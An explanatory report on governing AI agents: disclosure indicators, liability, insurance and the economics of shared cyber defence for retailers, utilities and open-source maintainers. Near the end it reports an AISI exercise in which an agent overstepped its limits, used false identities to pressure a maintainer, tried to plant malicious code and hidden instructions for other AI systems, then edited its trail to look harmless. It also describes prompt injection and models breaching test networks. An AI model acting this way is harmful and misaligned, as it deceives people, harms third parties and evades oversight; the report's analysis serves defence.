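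| Coping | Behavioural logging | Reviewable records of what agents did | The request, order, rule applied and amount for every decision |
| Coping | Tiered oversight | Routing of high-risk decisions to people | Unusual claims go to a clerk |
| Coping | Error remediation | Procedures to reverse, repair or compensate for harm | Correct a wrong refusal within a day and repay any resulting bank charges |
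| Adaptive | Identity binding | A verifiable identity and limited permissions for each agent | Its own login, which can pay only the card used for the purchase |
| Adaptive | Incident disclosure | Public reporting of incidents and near misses | Report serious failures to a public database |
| Adaptive | Discovery bounty | Rewards for outsiders who find problems | Pay customers who report a loophole |
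| Adaptive | Risk thresholds | Tiers of capability, defined in advance, below stated red lines | List the new powers, such as changing prices, that need the board's approval |
| Adaptive | Capability evaluation | Tests of abilities and limits before deployment | Run it on 1,000 past claims with known answers |
| Adaptive | External red teaming | Attacks by independent testers | Hire outsiders to trick it into paying |
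| Transformative | Defensive provision | AI tools that strengthen defences beyond the company's own products | Share its fraud-detection tool with smaller shops |
| Transformative | Customer governance | Tools that let customers control the agents they run | Nothing, unless it sells the agent to other firms |

Simons and colleagues designed the indicators for large companies that supply agents to others, and some of them fit a retailer poorly. A chain of 80 shops might leave external testing to its software supplier, and having no defensive tools to share should not count against it.

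The coping rows matter most for the retailer because tests before launch miss rare faults. If the agent handles 200,000 claims a year and mishandles 1 in 20,000, it will make about ten errors a year. A test on 1,000 past claims has a 95% chance of finding no errors (0.99995^1,000). The retailer will then depend on its records to find the errors and on its staff to correct them.

### What Microsoft disclosed

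Simons and colleagues tried the indicators on Microsoft, which sells agents to companies and governments. They had searched the governance documents of 201 companies for terms related to agents and read those of the six with the most matches. Microsoft publishes unusually detailed documents, so they reasoned that gaps in them would mean more than gaps at a company that publishes little. They gathered 21 documents, searched them for 306 keywords, and kept the 142 excerpts that matched an indicator.

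Microsoft's disclosures were strong on giving each agent an identity, testing agents before release and providing security products. For example, it offers a tool that finds agents with no accountable owner and another that blocks agents from taking harmful actions. These measures also help Microsoft sell agents to cautious customers.

The disclosures were weak where a commitment could cost Microsoft money or business. Simons and colleagues found no promise to shut agents down in an emergency and no commitment to compensate people whom an agent harms. Microsoft reported that none of its 2024 incidents resulted from AI malfunctions, but this depends on what the company counts as an incident. Microsoft also promotes "digital workers" that need less and less human involvement, although the Berkeley profile advises companies not to describe agents as employees. Microsoft requires notice to an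 internal office and further review for many high-risk uses, rather than banning them.

The number of excerpts is a poor guide to the strength of a commitment. Risk thresholds had 25 excerpts, more than any other indicator, yet Microsoft promises "further review and mitigations" for a model that reaches its "critical" tier, which includes the ability to fully automate AI research, and doesn't rule out deploying it. Error remediation had 15 excerpts, but "remediation" in them generally meant repairing computer systems. Simons and colleagues understate their evidence when they write that rapid intervention "was not discussed", because it includes a check that stops risky actions as an agent runs.

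The study covers only Microsoft and measures what the company publishes. Simons and colleagues could not check whether Microsoft follows the practices it describes or has others it keeps private. They haven't yet tested whether different people would code the same excerpts the same way, or whether companies that cover more indicators have fewer or milder incidents. Until someone does, covering all 16 indicators would show only that a company has written about the right subjects.

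### Why a firm stops short

Simons and colleagues suggest that the gaps follow from ordinary corporate incentives, so other companies may well have similar gaps. A firm spends on care until the next pound would save it less than a pound in losses of its own. It doesn't count losses that fall on other people unless something makes it pay for them.

Suppose the retailer is considering four measures, in the order below. Each figure covers one year and assumes the measures above it are already in place.

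| Measure | Cost | Retailer's losses avoided | Other people's losses avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A clerk approves refunds over £100 | £20,000 | £90,000 | £10,000 |
| Staff check the agent's records daily | £30,000 | £40,000 | £30,000 |
| Staff correct wrong refusals within a day | £40,000 | £15,000 | £70,000 |
| A clerk approves every refund | £200,000 | £20,000 | £30,000 |

The retailer will buy the first two measures because they save it more than they cost. It will skip the third, which costs £40,000 and saves it only £15,000, mostly by keeping customers who would otherwise shop elsewhere. That measure would save £85,000 if everyone's losses were counted, so society loses £45,000 a year from the retailer's decision. The fourth measure isn't worth buying on either calculation.

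The first two measures resemble the areas where Microsoft disclosed most, and the third resembles the remedies it left out. This doesn't prove the explanation, because the study measured disclosure, not spending. Companies advertise what they sell, and a lawyer might advise against publishing a promise that a victim could quote in court. Microsoft's public documents could therefore show the same gaps even if its private practice were much better.

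Reputation can close part of the gap, since customers may leave a shop that treats them badly. It does less to protect people who aren't customers. If the refund agent followed a fraudster's hidden instructions and attacked another company's computers, the victims couldn't respond by taking their business elsewhere, because they never bought from the shop.

### Making deployers pay for harm

Liability gives the retailer a reason to prevent other people's losses. If it had to cover the £70,000 in the third row, correcting wrong refusals would save it £85,000 in all, so it would spend the £40,000. It still wouldn't have a clerk approve every refund, so full liability needn't make firms wastefully cautious.

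Courts have given companies little room to blame the software. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, according to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. A retailer that prints "AI can make mistakes" below its refund agent may get less protection from the warning than it expects.

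In the United States, the law on AI agents is unsettled. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that courts will apply the existing rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. Under those rules, a company may be bound by what it authorised, by what an outsider reasonably believed it had authorised, or by an unauthorised act whose benefits it knowingly accepted. If the refund agent promised a customer £80, the retailer could struggle to argue that the agent lacked the authority. In one of the few relevant American cases, *Mobley v. Workday*, a court let discrimination claims proceed against a company that supplies AI screening tools to employers, without deciding who was right.

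These rules are harder to apply when an agent harms strangers. The Business Times gives the example of a personal assistant agent that can't book a class for its user because a server is down, so it hacks the server and leaks other people's data. The victims have never dealt with the user or the company that built the agent. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, a negligence claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a recognised injury. Proving this takes records of what the agent did, which the company being sued usually holds. A deployer that keeps poor records could therefore be harder to sue, unless courts treat missing records as a sign of fault.

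Companies also use contracts to shift responsibility to each other. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. That makes sense when a mistake results from permissions, which the customer controls, but much less sense when it results from a flaw in the model, which only the provider can fix. In October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill, not yet law, that could expose both builders and operators of agents to civil and criminal liability when those agents hack something.

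Even clear liability rules work poorly for very small and very large harms. A customer who wrongly loses a £60 refund will rarely sue. In the retailer's case, correcting wrong refusals costs £40,000. If customers recover a quarter of the £70,000, correcting the refusals saves the retailer only £32,500. They would have to recover more than about 36% for the savings to exceed the cost. A regulator that can fine the retailer for the whole pattern of errors would help more than relying on thousands of customers to sue individually.

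At the other extreme, the firm may be too poor to pay for the harm it causes. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Suppose a small software company with £2 million in assets supplies refund agents to 500 retailers, and each year there is a 1% chance of a flaw that costs other people £30 million. The expected harm is £300,000 a year, but the company can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss is £20,000. A £100,000 safeguard that halves the risk would prevent £150,000 of expected harm but save the company only £10,000. The company won't buy the safeguard, even if it is certain a court would hold it responsible.

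A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found 137% more AI-related lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Nearly a quarter of the cases studied were patent or copyright disputes. The count doesn't show whether the lawsuits made deployers more careful.

### What insurance does to the incentive

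One way to deal with judgment-proof firms is to make them buy insurance. The panel that Keith covered discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, an American law that requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, but caps their total liability. If the small software company had to insure the full £30 million, a premium that matched the risk would be at least £300,000 a year. The safeguard would cut the premium to about £150,000, so the company would now save £50,000 a year after paying for the safeguard.

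*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how insurance could spread better practices across the economy. Firms adopt them to get lower premiums, and insurers' requirements turn them into standards. This works only if insurers know which safeguards reduce losses, check which firms use them, and charge those firms less.

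Most cover today doesn't work that way. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, cites the broker Aon's estimate that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that ordinary policies neither include nor exclude it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the risk from agents "largely unpriced". A retailer with silent cover may pay the same premium whether its agent can refund £100 or £10,000. People harmed by the agent might get compensation, but the retailer has less reason to take care than if it had no insurance.

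Insurers are also preparing to exclude AI. In July 2025, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for the American market, published forms that remove coverage for claims arising from generative AI. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that there were 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance. State regulators had rejected less than 1% of AI exclusion filings, according to presenters quoted in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

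A record in force means an insurer may use the exclusion, not that it has added it to any policy. AIG, for instance, told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the rollout so far as limited, and Insurance Journal found no leading court case on how to interpret the new wording.

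The broadest ISO form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. It would matter little for the refund agent's usual mistakes, which lose people money but cause no injury or property damage. It could matter if the agent falsely told a customer's bank that she was a thief. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for professional errors and directors' liability policies. It applies to almost any use of AI, including a failure to notice that someone else's content was made with AI.

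Insurers and brokers disagree about whether exclusions help. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the forms and argues that without exclusions underwriters might refuse to insure some firms. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, calls excluding AI a "backward step" that will cause more disputes. The effect of exclusions on incentives depends on the deployer's wealth. A rich retailer without cover bears its own losses and so has a strong reason to prevent them, while a poor one may go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid.

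A smaller group of insurers now sells policies written for AI. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people coded each pairing as expressly covered, silent, excluded or lacking a public position. Leung and colleagues found that insurers specialise. Munich Re, for example, focuses on models whose performance declines, and Coalition on deepfakes. The researchers relied on public materials, including marketing, and treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound. They didn't measure which claims insurers pay.

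The refund agent can see private data, read messages from strangers, and communicate with the outside world, a combination that Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Anyone who can slip instructions into a message may be able to make such an agent leak that data. For a similar case, Leung and colleagues recommend putting controls in place before turning to insurance. The retailer could, for instance, let the agent see only the order under discussion, which would leave an attacker with little to steal.

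After that, insurance could make sense for the remaining errors. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that the insurer Cowbell planned to offer small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. It is meant to cover agents that exceed their authority, act without a required approval or send money to the wrong place. Buyers need to read the definitions in such policies, because Bloomberg Law notes that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A retailer whose software switches automatically to its supplier's latest model could lose its cover without noticing.

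A deployer's cyber insurance won't automatically cover the damage its agent does to others. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that a typical cyber policy pays the business that suffers an attack, whether a person or an AI agent carried it out. The victim's insurer may therefore pay first, and the deployer will bear the cost only if that insurer sues and wins.

Correlated failures remain the hardest to insure, because a flaw in one widely used model could bring claims from most of an insurer's customers in the same week. Leung and colleagues regard customers' dependence on a few models as the one new problem for insurers. The available cover is also small compared with what the biggest AI companies might owe. Munich Re covers model errors up to $50 million, while specialist insurers estimate potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. *Underwriting the Agent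 Economy* argues that cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

Many of these warnings come from people who sell AI insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry consider them overblown and part of a campaign to promote new products. The evidence so far consists of filings, policy descriptions and estimates of exposure. Knowing whether insurance makes agents safer would require comparing incident rates between deployers with AI cover and similar deployers without it, and the evidence doesn't yet include that comparison.

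### Purchasing terms and management standards

A large customer can demand more care from a supplier before signing a contract. Bloomberg Law suggests that companies require insurance, and compensation if something goes wrong, in their agreements with AI vendors and customers. A supermarket group that buys refund software for 2,000 shops could also insist on exportable records, a working stop control and notice before the supplier changes the model. Once the supplier builds these features for one customer, it can offer them to smaller shops at little extra cost.

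But buyers mostly bargain for themselves. The supermarket wants protection from wrong payments and has less reason to negotiate for shoppers the agent wrongly refuses. A small shop has to accept the supplier's terms. Sellers also set conditions for buyers. Microsoft, for example, requires business customers to have human oversight and access controls. A public buyer is better placed to protect people outside the contract, since a city council that deploys a benefits agent answers to the residents it might harm. The council could refuse any system without a route for appeal and a budget for correcting mistakes. Bloomberg Law offers its suggestions as legal advice, without data on how many companies follow them or what difference they make.

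Management standards describe what reasonable care might look like. The Berkeley profile builds on a general AI risk framework from the American standards agency NIST. It recommends that companies define an agent's authority, set the points at which a person must approve its actions, and plan how to repair its mistakes. A company can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification shows that the retailer has a process for handling risks, but a clever fraudster might still fool its refund agent.

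Nobody has to follow the Berkeley profile, and Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary in early 2026. With only a voluntary standard, the third measure would still cost the retailer £40,000 and save it £15,000. A standard is more useful when courts, insurers and buyers refer to it. A court could ask whether the retailer had planned how to repair mistakes, an insurer could charge more if it hadn't, and a buyer could make the plan a condition of sale. None of them would need to write its own definition of care, but any faults in the standard would then affect all their decisions.

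Standards can also miss the decisions that matter most to everyone else. When Simons and colleagues matched the Berkeley profile's high-priority practices to their own indicators, they found no practice that covered how widely a company deploys its agents. The retailer could follow all those practices in one shop, extend the agent to all 80 the next day, and still comply, even though a single flaw could then affect all 80 shops instead of one.

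## Security practice outside the AI laboratories

A careful deployer still depends on software that other people wrote. The retailer's refund agent runs on a rented model, but also on an operating system, a payment program and dozens of small free components. When one of these has a flaw that could let an intruder in, the retailer has to wait for someone else to write a fix, then install it before criminals exploit the flaw. AI speeds up parts of this work for both defenders and attackers, but defenders have to do the slowest part.

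### From a flaw to an installed repair

Suppose a volunteer maintains a free component that decodes messages between machines. A manufacturer builds it into its controllers, and a water company uses one of these controllers to run its pumps. The component has a flaw that would let an outsider take over the controller.

A researcher finds the flaw and confirms it by demonstrating it on a test machine. She tells the volunteer privately and agrees to keep the flaw secret for a set period, often 90 days, so that criminals don't hear of it first. The volunteer writes and tests a repair, then releases a new version of the component. The manufacturer then has to build that version into an update for its controllers, and the water company has to install the update.

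| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | Searching code for mistakes | Getting hold of code or equipment that isn't public |
| Confirmation | Building a demonstration | Checking whether the flaw matters on real equipment |
| Private notice | Drafting the report | Finding the person responsible and waiting for a reply |
| Repair | Suggesting and testing a change | The volunteer's spare time to review it |
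| Release | Checking that other programs still work | The manufacturer's own tests and approvals |
| Installation | Finding which machines have the flaw | Old equipment, short-handed staff and permission to stop the pumps |

AI can help with repair as well as discovery. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. But no model can decide that a town will go without water on Tuesday night. John Strand, who owns a security firm, says that many old industrial systems are hard to replace and that operators can't always separate them from the rest of the network without causing serious problems. His comments appear in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that control physical equipment.)

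Releasing a repair also reveals the flaw to attackers. Defenders are exposed if attackers build a working attack before they install the repair, and they stay exposed until they install it. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days after the release to build an attack. An office that took 20 days to install repairs was not exposed, and a water company that took 120 days was exposed for 90. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the water company's exposure rises by about a third, to 119 days. The office is now exposed for 19 days, even though it installs repairs as quickly as before.

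Faster discovery and repair don't shorten either period, because both start at the release. They help if criminals find the flaw independently, since exposure then begins before any repair exists.

The water company can also protect itself without installing anything, by closing the controller's outside connection. If it does so on the second day, and the attack needs that connection, the company is exposed for one day instead of 119. For perhaps four months, though, engineers must drive to the pumping station to change a setting.

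### What the official tests found

AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete on its own with an 80% chance of success, where length is the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster one, partly because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and both models nearly always completed them.

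AISI's simulated networks are a harder test. In May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten it completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. Both networks were small and had no defenders. AISI then built a better-protected network, Zero Energy, and did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)).

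The typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours, which may refer to the fastest run. The test network took five months to design and build.

AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them. That fairly describes the models' skill, but real companies may be harder to break into than the simulated network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections. The network had automated defences but nobody to respond to an alarm, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber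 Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports.

Most attackers probably don't need that much skill yet. In autumn 2026, attackers reached hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with ordinary office computers. When the SANS Institute, a security training company, asked industrial operators how attackers first got in, 44% named devices reachable from the internet in 2026, up from 33%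 in 2025. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, found that the entry points were largely unchanged but the attacks were faster, more numerous and harder to notice (Help Net Security, *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one*, 2026). Because of automated scanning, operators can no longer assume that nobody will stumble on an obscure pump controller.

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) had already given business leaders a similar message on 22 June. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They asked leaders to disconnect systems that don't need outside connections, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported equipment, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for break-ins. The agencies acknowledged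 that none of these actions was new. In December the NCSC went further and advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly. A water company whose only controller is 20 years old can't take it offline without another way to run its pumps.

### Three kinds of shared protection

Organisations that share a network or a piece of software also share some of its protection, and each may hope that another will pay. The economist Hal Varian showed in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) that the outcome depends on how their efforts combine. Suppose that organisation *i* puts in effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit, and that a working system is worth *v*ᵢ to it. If *F* is the resulting level of protection and *P*(*F*) the chance that the system keeps working, the organisation's payoff is

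*v*ᵢ*P*(*F*) − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

Varian compared three versions of *F*:

- Total effort: *F* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ, so everyone's work adds up.
- Weakest link: *F* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ), so the least careful organisation sets the protection for all.
- Best shot: *F* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ), so only the largest single effort counts.

An invented example shows who does too little in each case. A bank, a hospital and a small water company share a system. If it failed, the bank would lose £3 million, the hospital £1.5 million and the water company £600,000. With no protection, the chance of failure is 40%. Each unit of protection costs £100,000 and halves the remaining chance, so the first unit cuts it by 20 percentage points, the second by 10, the third by five and the fourth by 2.5. If each acted alone, the bank would buy three units, the hospital two and the water company one.

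| Case | What they buy if each looks after itself | Chance of failure | What would be best for the three together | Chance of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total effort | Bank buys three units, the others none | 5% | Four units in total | 2.5% |
| Weakest link | At most one unit each | 20% | Two units each | 10% |
| Best shot | Bank buys three units or hospital buys two, the others none | 5% or 10% | One of them buys four units | 2.5% |

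With total effort, the bank stops after three units because a fourth would save it only £75,000, even though it would save the bank, the hospital and the water company £127,500 in total. The hospital and the water company buy nothing because the bank has already bought as much as they would want. Searching for flaws in a large shared program is roughly a case of total effort, since each extra hour of searching adds something. When Google tests open-source software, for example, smaller users benefit for free.

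In the weakest-link case, the water company won't buy a second unit, which would cost £100,000 and save it £60,000. The bank and the hospital then have no reason to buy one either. All three would be better off if the bank gave the water company slightly more than £40,000 towards it. The bank would spend about £140,000, including its own unit, and save £300,000. The problem arises because the three stand to lose different amounts. If their potential losses were equal, each would want the level of security that was best for the group, although all three could still end up buying nothing if each expected the others to do the same.

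The attacks on American water systems fit this case, but mainly within each utility. Where operators had not separated pump controllers from office computers, one device with a default password could expose the rest. Better passwords in the next town would not have prevented this. The case applies across utilities only when they share a supplier or a connection, or when an attacker is willing to disrupt any town and looks for the easiest one.

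In the best-shot case, if the hospital has already bought two units, the bank leaves the work to the hospital, even though the bank has twice as much to lose. The hospital's units don't add to the bank's, so the bank would have to pay £300,000 for three of its own, which would save it only £150,000. Similarly, one good repair to open-source software is enough for every user, so once a volunteer has taken on the job, the companies that depend on her have little reason to take it over.

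### Advice for organisations with small budgets

On 27 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), more than 100 technology, security and financial firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Visa, published an open letter about AI-enabled attacks. The text is in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The signatories ask every organisation to treat its worst weaknesses as emergencies, and to use other protections where a patch would interrupt an essential service. They want security companies to help operators install tools and check that repairs work, and governments to fund essential services that lack staff or money. They also ask AI developers to give defenders "significant funding" and model access.

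The letter therefore recognises the weakest-link problem, but it contains no financial commitments from the firms that signed it. The security research firm IANS collects criticism of the letter from its advisers in *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026). Wolfgang Goerlich counted 116 signatories, none of them a hospital or water utility. Summer Craze Fowler asked who at a local water company would build the controls that an AI model needs. She proposed a corps of trained defenders and subsidised tools instead of more letters.

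The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI), a group of nearly 50 large companies, published *The Warning Before the Wave* on 25 November. It advises chief executives to ask which services they must protect first, how quickly they can act on a serious weakness, whether real tests show they can recover, and who is accountable for the remaining risks. Free Press Journal's *AI Gives Hackers A Dangerous Edge* explains that executives should begin by reviewing these matters within 30 days. The guidance also covers limits on what AI agents can access and a way to suspend them immediately.

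In its announcement, carried by Business News This Week, ACI is unusually frank that a security change meant to improve a system can interrupt service, and it warns that companies are now making many such changes at once. It recommends testing changes before wider release and using temporary protections while engineers prepare a permanent repair. This is sensible for a power company with a test laboratory, but a small water company with one controller can test only on the controller that runs its pumps, so it depends on the manufacturer to test properly.

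The OT Cyber Coalition, an American industry group, held four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and security before it published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* on 17 November. In the paper, the coalition makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the Administration to raise basic security, enable the use of AI for defence in industrial systems, and keep services running during disruption. They include funding for operators with few resources and protection for equipment that can't be patched.

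| Advice | Whom it addresses | What a small water company could get from it | Who would pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five Eyes statement | Boards and executives | Five basic measures | The company |
| Open letter | All organisations, security firms, governments and AI developers | Possible funding, tools and hands-on help | Undecided |
| ACI guidance | Chief executives and senior technical staff | Four questions and advice on temporary protections | The company |
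| OT Cyber Coalition report | Congress and the Administration | Proposed funding and better protection for old equipment | Taxpayers, if Congress agrees |

The OT Cyber Coalition's advice suits small organisations best, because its proposals would change what they can afford, but it also depends most on other people's decisions. In October the coalition separately proposed a federal directive on operational technology, which would bind only federal agencies, not a town's water company. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, an older workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, had already called for money, training data and staff for poorer operators.

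Strand considers the coalition's advice excellent but 15 or 20 years late, and thinks it may not offer organisations with old equipment a realistic way to follow it. His concern is reasonable for separating networks, which could take a small utility years. But some of the weaknesses exploited in the water attacks were easy to fix. Changing a default password takes minutes, and disconnecting a pump controller from the internet costs little in equipment, though staff may have to visit it more often. A small company could reasonably take these two steps before adopting advanced AI tools.

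It could also put simple limits on any AI it already uses. In SANS's survey, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI in their industrial operations. Of the working deployments, 26% could send data or commands back to control systems, and the operators of another 26% didn't know whether theirs could. Hoffman recommends that the control system reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values change, flag anything unusual and require a person to approve safety-related changes. For example, if a pump normally adds 1 milligram of chlorine per litre of water, the controller could reject any instruction above 3, whether it came from a faulty AI system or an intruder.

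Money for security tools won't be enough if few people know how the plant works. In another SANS survey, of 696 industrial security practitioners, 43% named budget as the main barrier to expanding the detection systems that caught the most incidents. But 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. Only 15% said they could run critical processes safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. Every security chief who answered a smaller companion survey expected the plant to keep running if attackers took over its office systems (Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026)). Few had tested that assumption, though they may know about reserves that their engineers don't. Only 58% of the exercises required the operators who would work the valves to take part.

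Small organisations could share security staff. If a security engineer costs £80,000 a year, ten water companies could employ one for £8,000 each. She could change passwords, keep a list of each company's equipment and run one drill a year at each plant. She couldn't respond to attacks on all ten at once, so sharing an engineer would help more with prevention than with recovery when several companies fail together.

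Such a service might soon matter legally too. National Law Review reads the open letter as a sign that the standard of "reasonable safeguards" is rising, and expects more class actions against organisations that suffer attacks. Large companies can respond by spending more, but a small utility might pay lawyers with money it could have spent on an engineer.

### A maintainer under pressure

Volunteers who maintain open-source software have even less support than small utilities, and one volunteer's mistake can affect thousands of organisations. In the summer of 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive one of these maintainers.

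AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code (AISI's *Incident Report* (2026)).

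AISI found no resulting harm. It noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all runs within an hour. It then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring, and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The incident doesn't show how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use. The models lacked their usual filters, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. A mistake in some of the instructions also implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but agents in other runs acted the same way with correct instructions. AISI can't yet say how far the agent treated the exercise as fiction. The maintainer had to deal with the false identities and malicious code in any case.

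People have used this method too. In 2024 an engineer, Andres Freund, noticed a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of its volunteer maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow and should share control. The agent in AISI's test was active for four days at most, which may be one reason it failed. An attacker with cheap agents could patiently work on gaining the trust of hundreds of maintainers at once.

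Open-source projects combine two of Varian's cases. Repair is a best-shot case, because one person's good work protects everyone. Approval is a weakest-link case when any one maintainer can accept a change, because an attacker needs to fool only the most tired or trusting of them. Adding maintainers therefore makes repairs easier to get but can also make it easier to get a malicious change accepted. Requiring two people to approve each change reduces this risk, but many small projects have only one maintainer.

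An overworked maintainer might use an AI tool to review code changes. The tool would catch some mistakes, but the agent in AISI's test planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find and follow. AISI concluded that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A member of the public who distrusted the agent's code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

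### Bug reports and who pays for them

AI-generated bug reports can help these volunteers or overwhelm them. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free tool that countless programs use to transfer data. In July 2025 he wrote that about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year were AI-generated junk, and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Later that year a researcher, Joshua Rogers, used AI tools to produce lists of suspected mistakes in curl that led to about 50 fixes. The difference is probably due in part to better tools and in part to having a skilled person choose what to send. Stenberg ended curl's cash rewards for security reports in January 2026 to remove a reason for sending junk.

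Models have improved a great deal since then, so the share of junk reports has probably fallen. But accurate reports also take time to handle. Suppose a volunteer has six hours a week and needs one hour to check each report and four more to fix each real flaw.

| Reports a week | Real flaws | Hours needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 10, mostly junk | 1 | 14 |
| 10, mostly accurate | 8 | 42 |
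| 10, mostly accurate, each with a demonstration and a tested repair | 8 | 10.5 |

The last row allows 15 minutes to check each report and an hour to review each repair. In this example, accurate reports create three times as much work as junk reports. They are still worth having, because the flaws exist whether or not anyone reports them, and criminals can search with the same tools. The surge should also pass once researchers have found most of the old flaws, unless AI helps people write new ones just as fast. People who find flaws with AI could help most by including a tested repair with each report and spacing their reports out.

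Even then, the volunteer in the last row is 4.5 hours a week short. At £60 an hour, paying for that time would cost about £14,000 a year. If 500 companies use her component and split the cost, each would pay £28 a year, far less than a single break-in would cost any of them. But this is a best-shot problem, so each company can wait for another to pay, and many don't know that they use the component at all. In a 2024 survey by the software company Tidelift, 60% of maintainers described themselves as unpaid.

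A large beneficiary or a government can fund the work without waiting for others to contribute. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, for example, pays for work on open-source software that many others rely on. The open letter asks AI developers to share tools, playbooks and threat assessments with open-source maintainers, but it requests "significant funding" specifically for the defenders of critical infrastructure. Tools would help the volunteer maintainer with the hour she spends checking each report, but they wouldn't give her a colleague to approve changes with or someone to take over when she stops.

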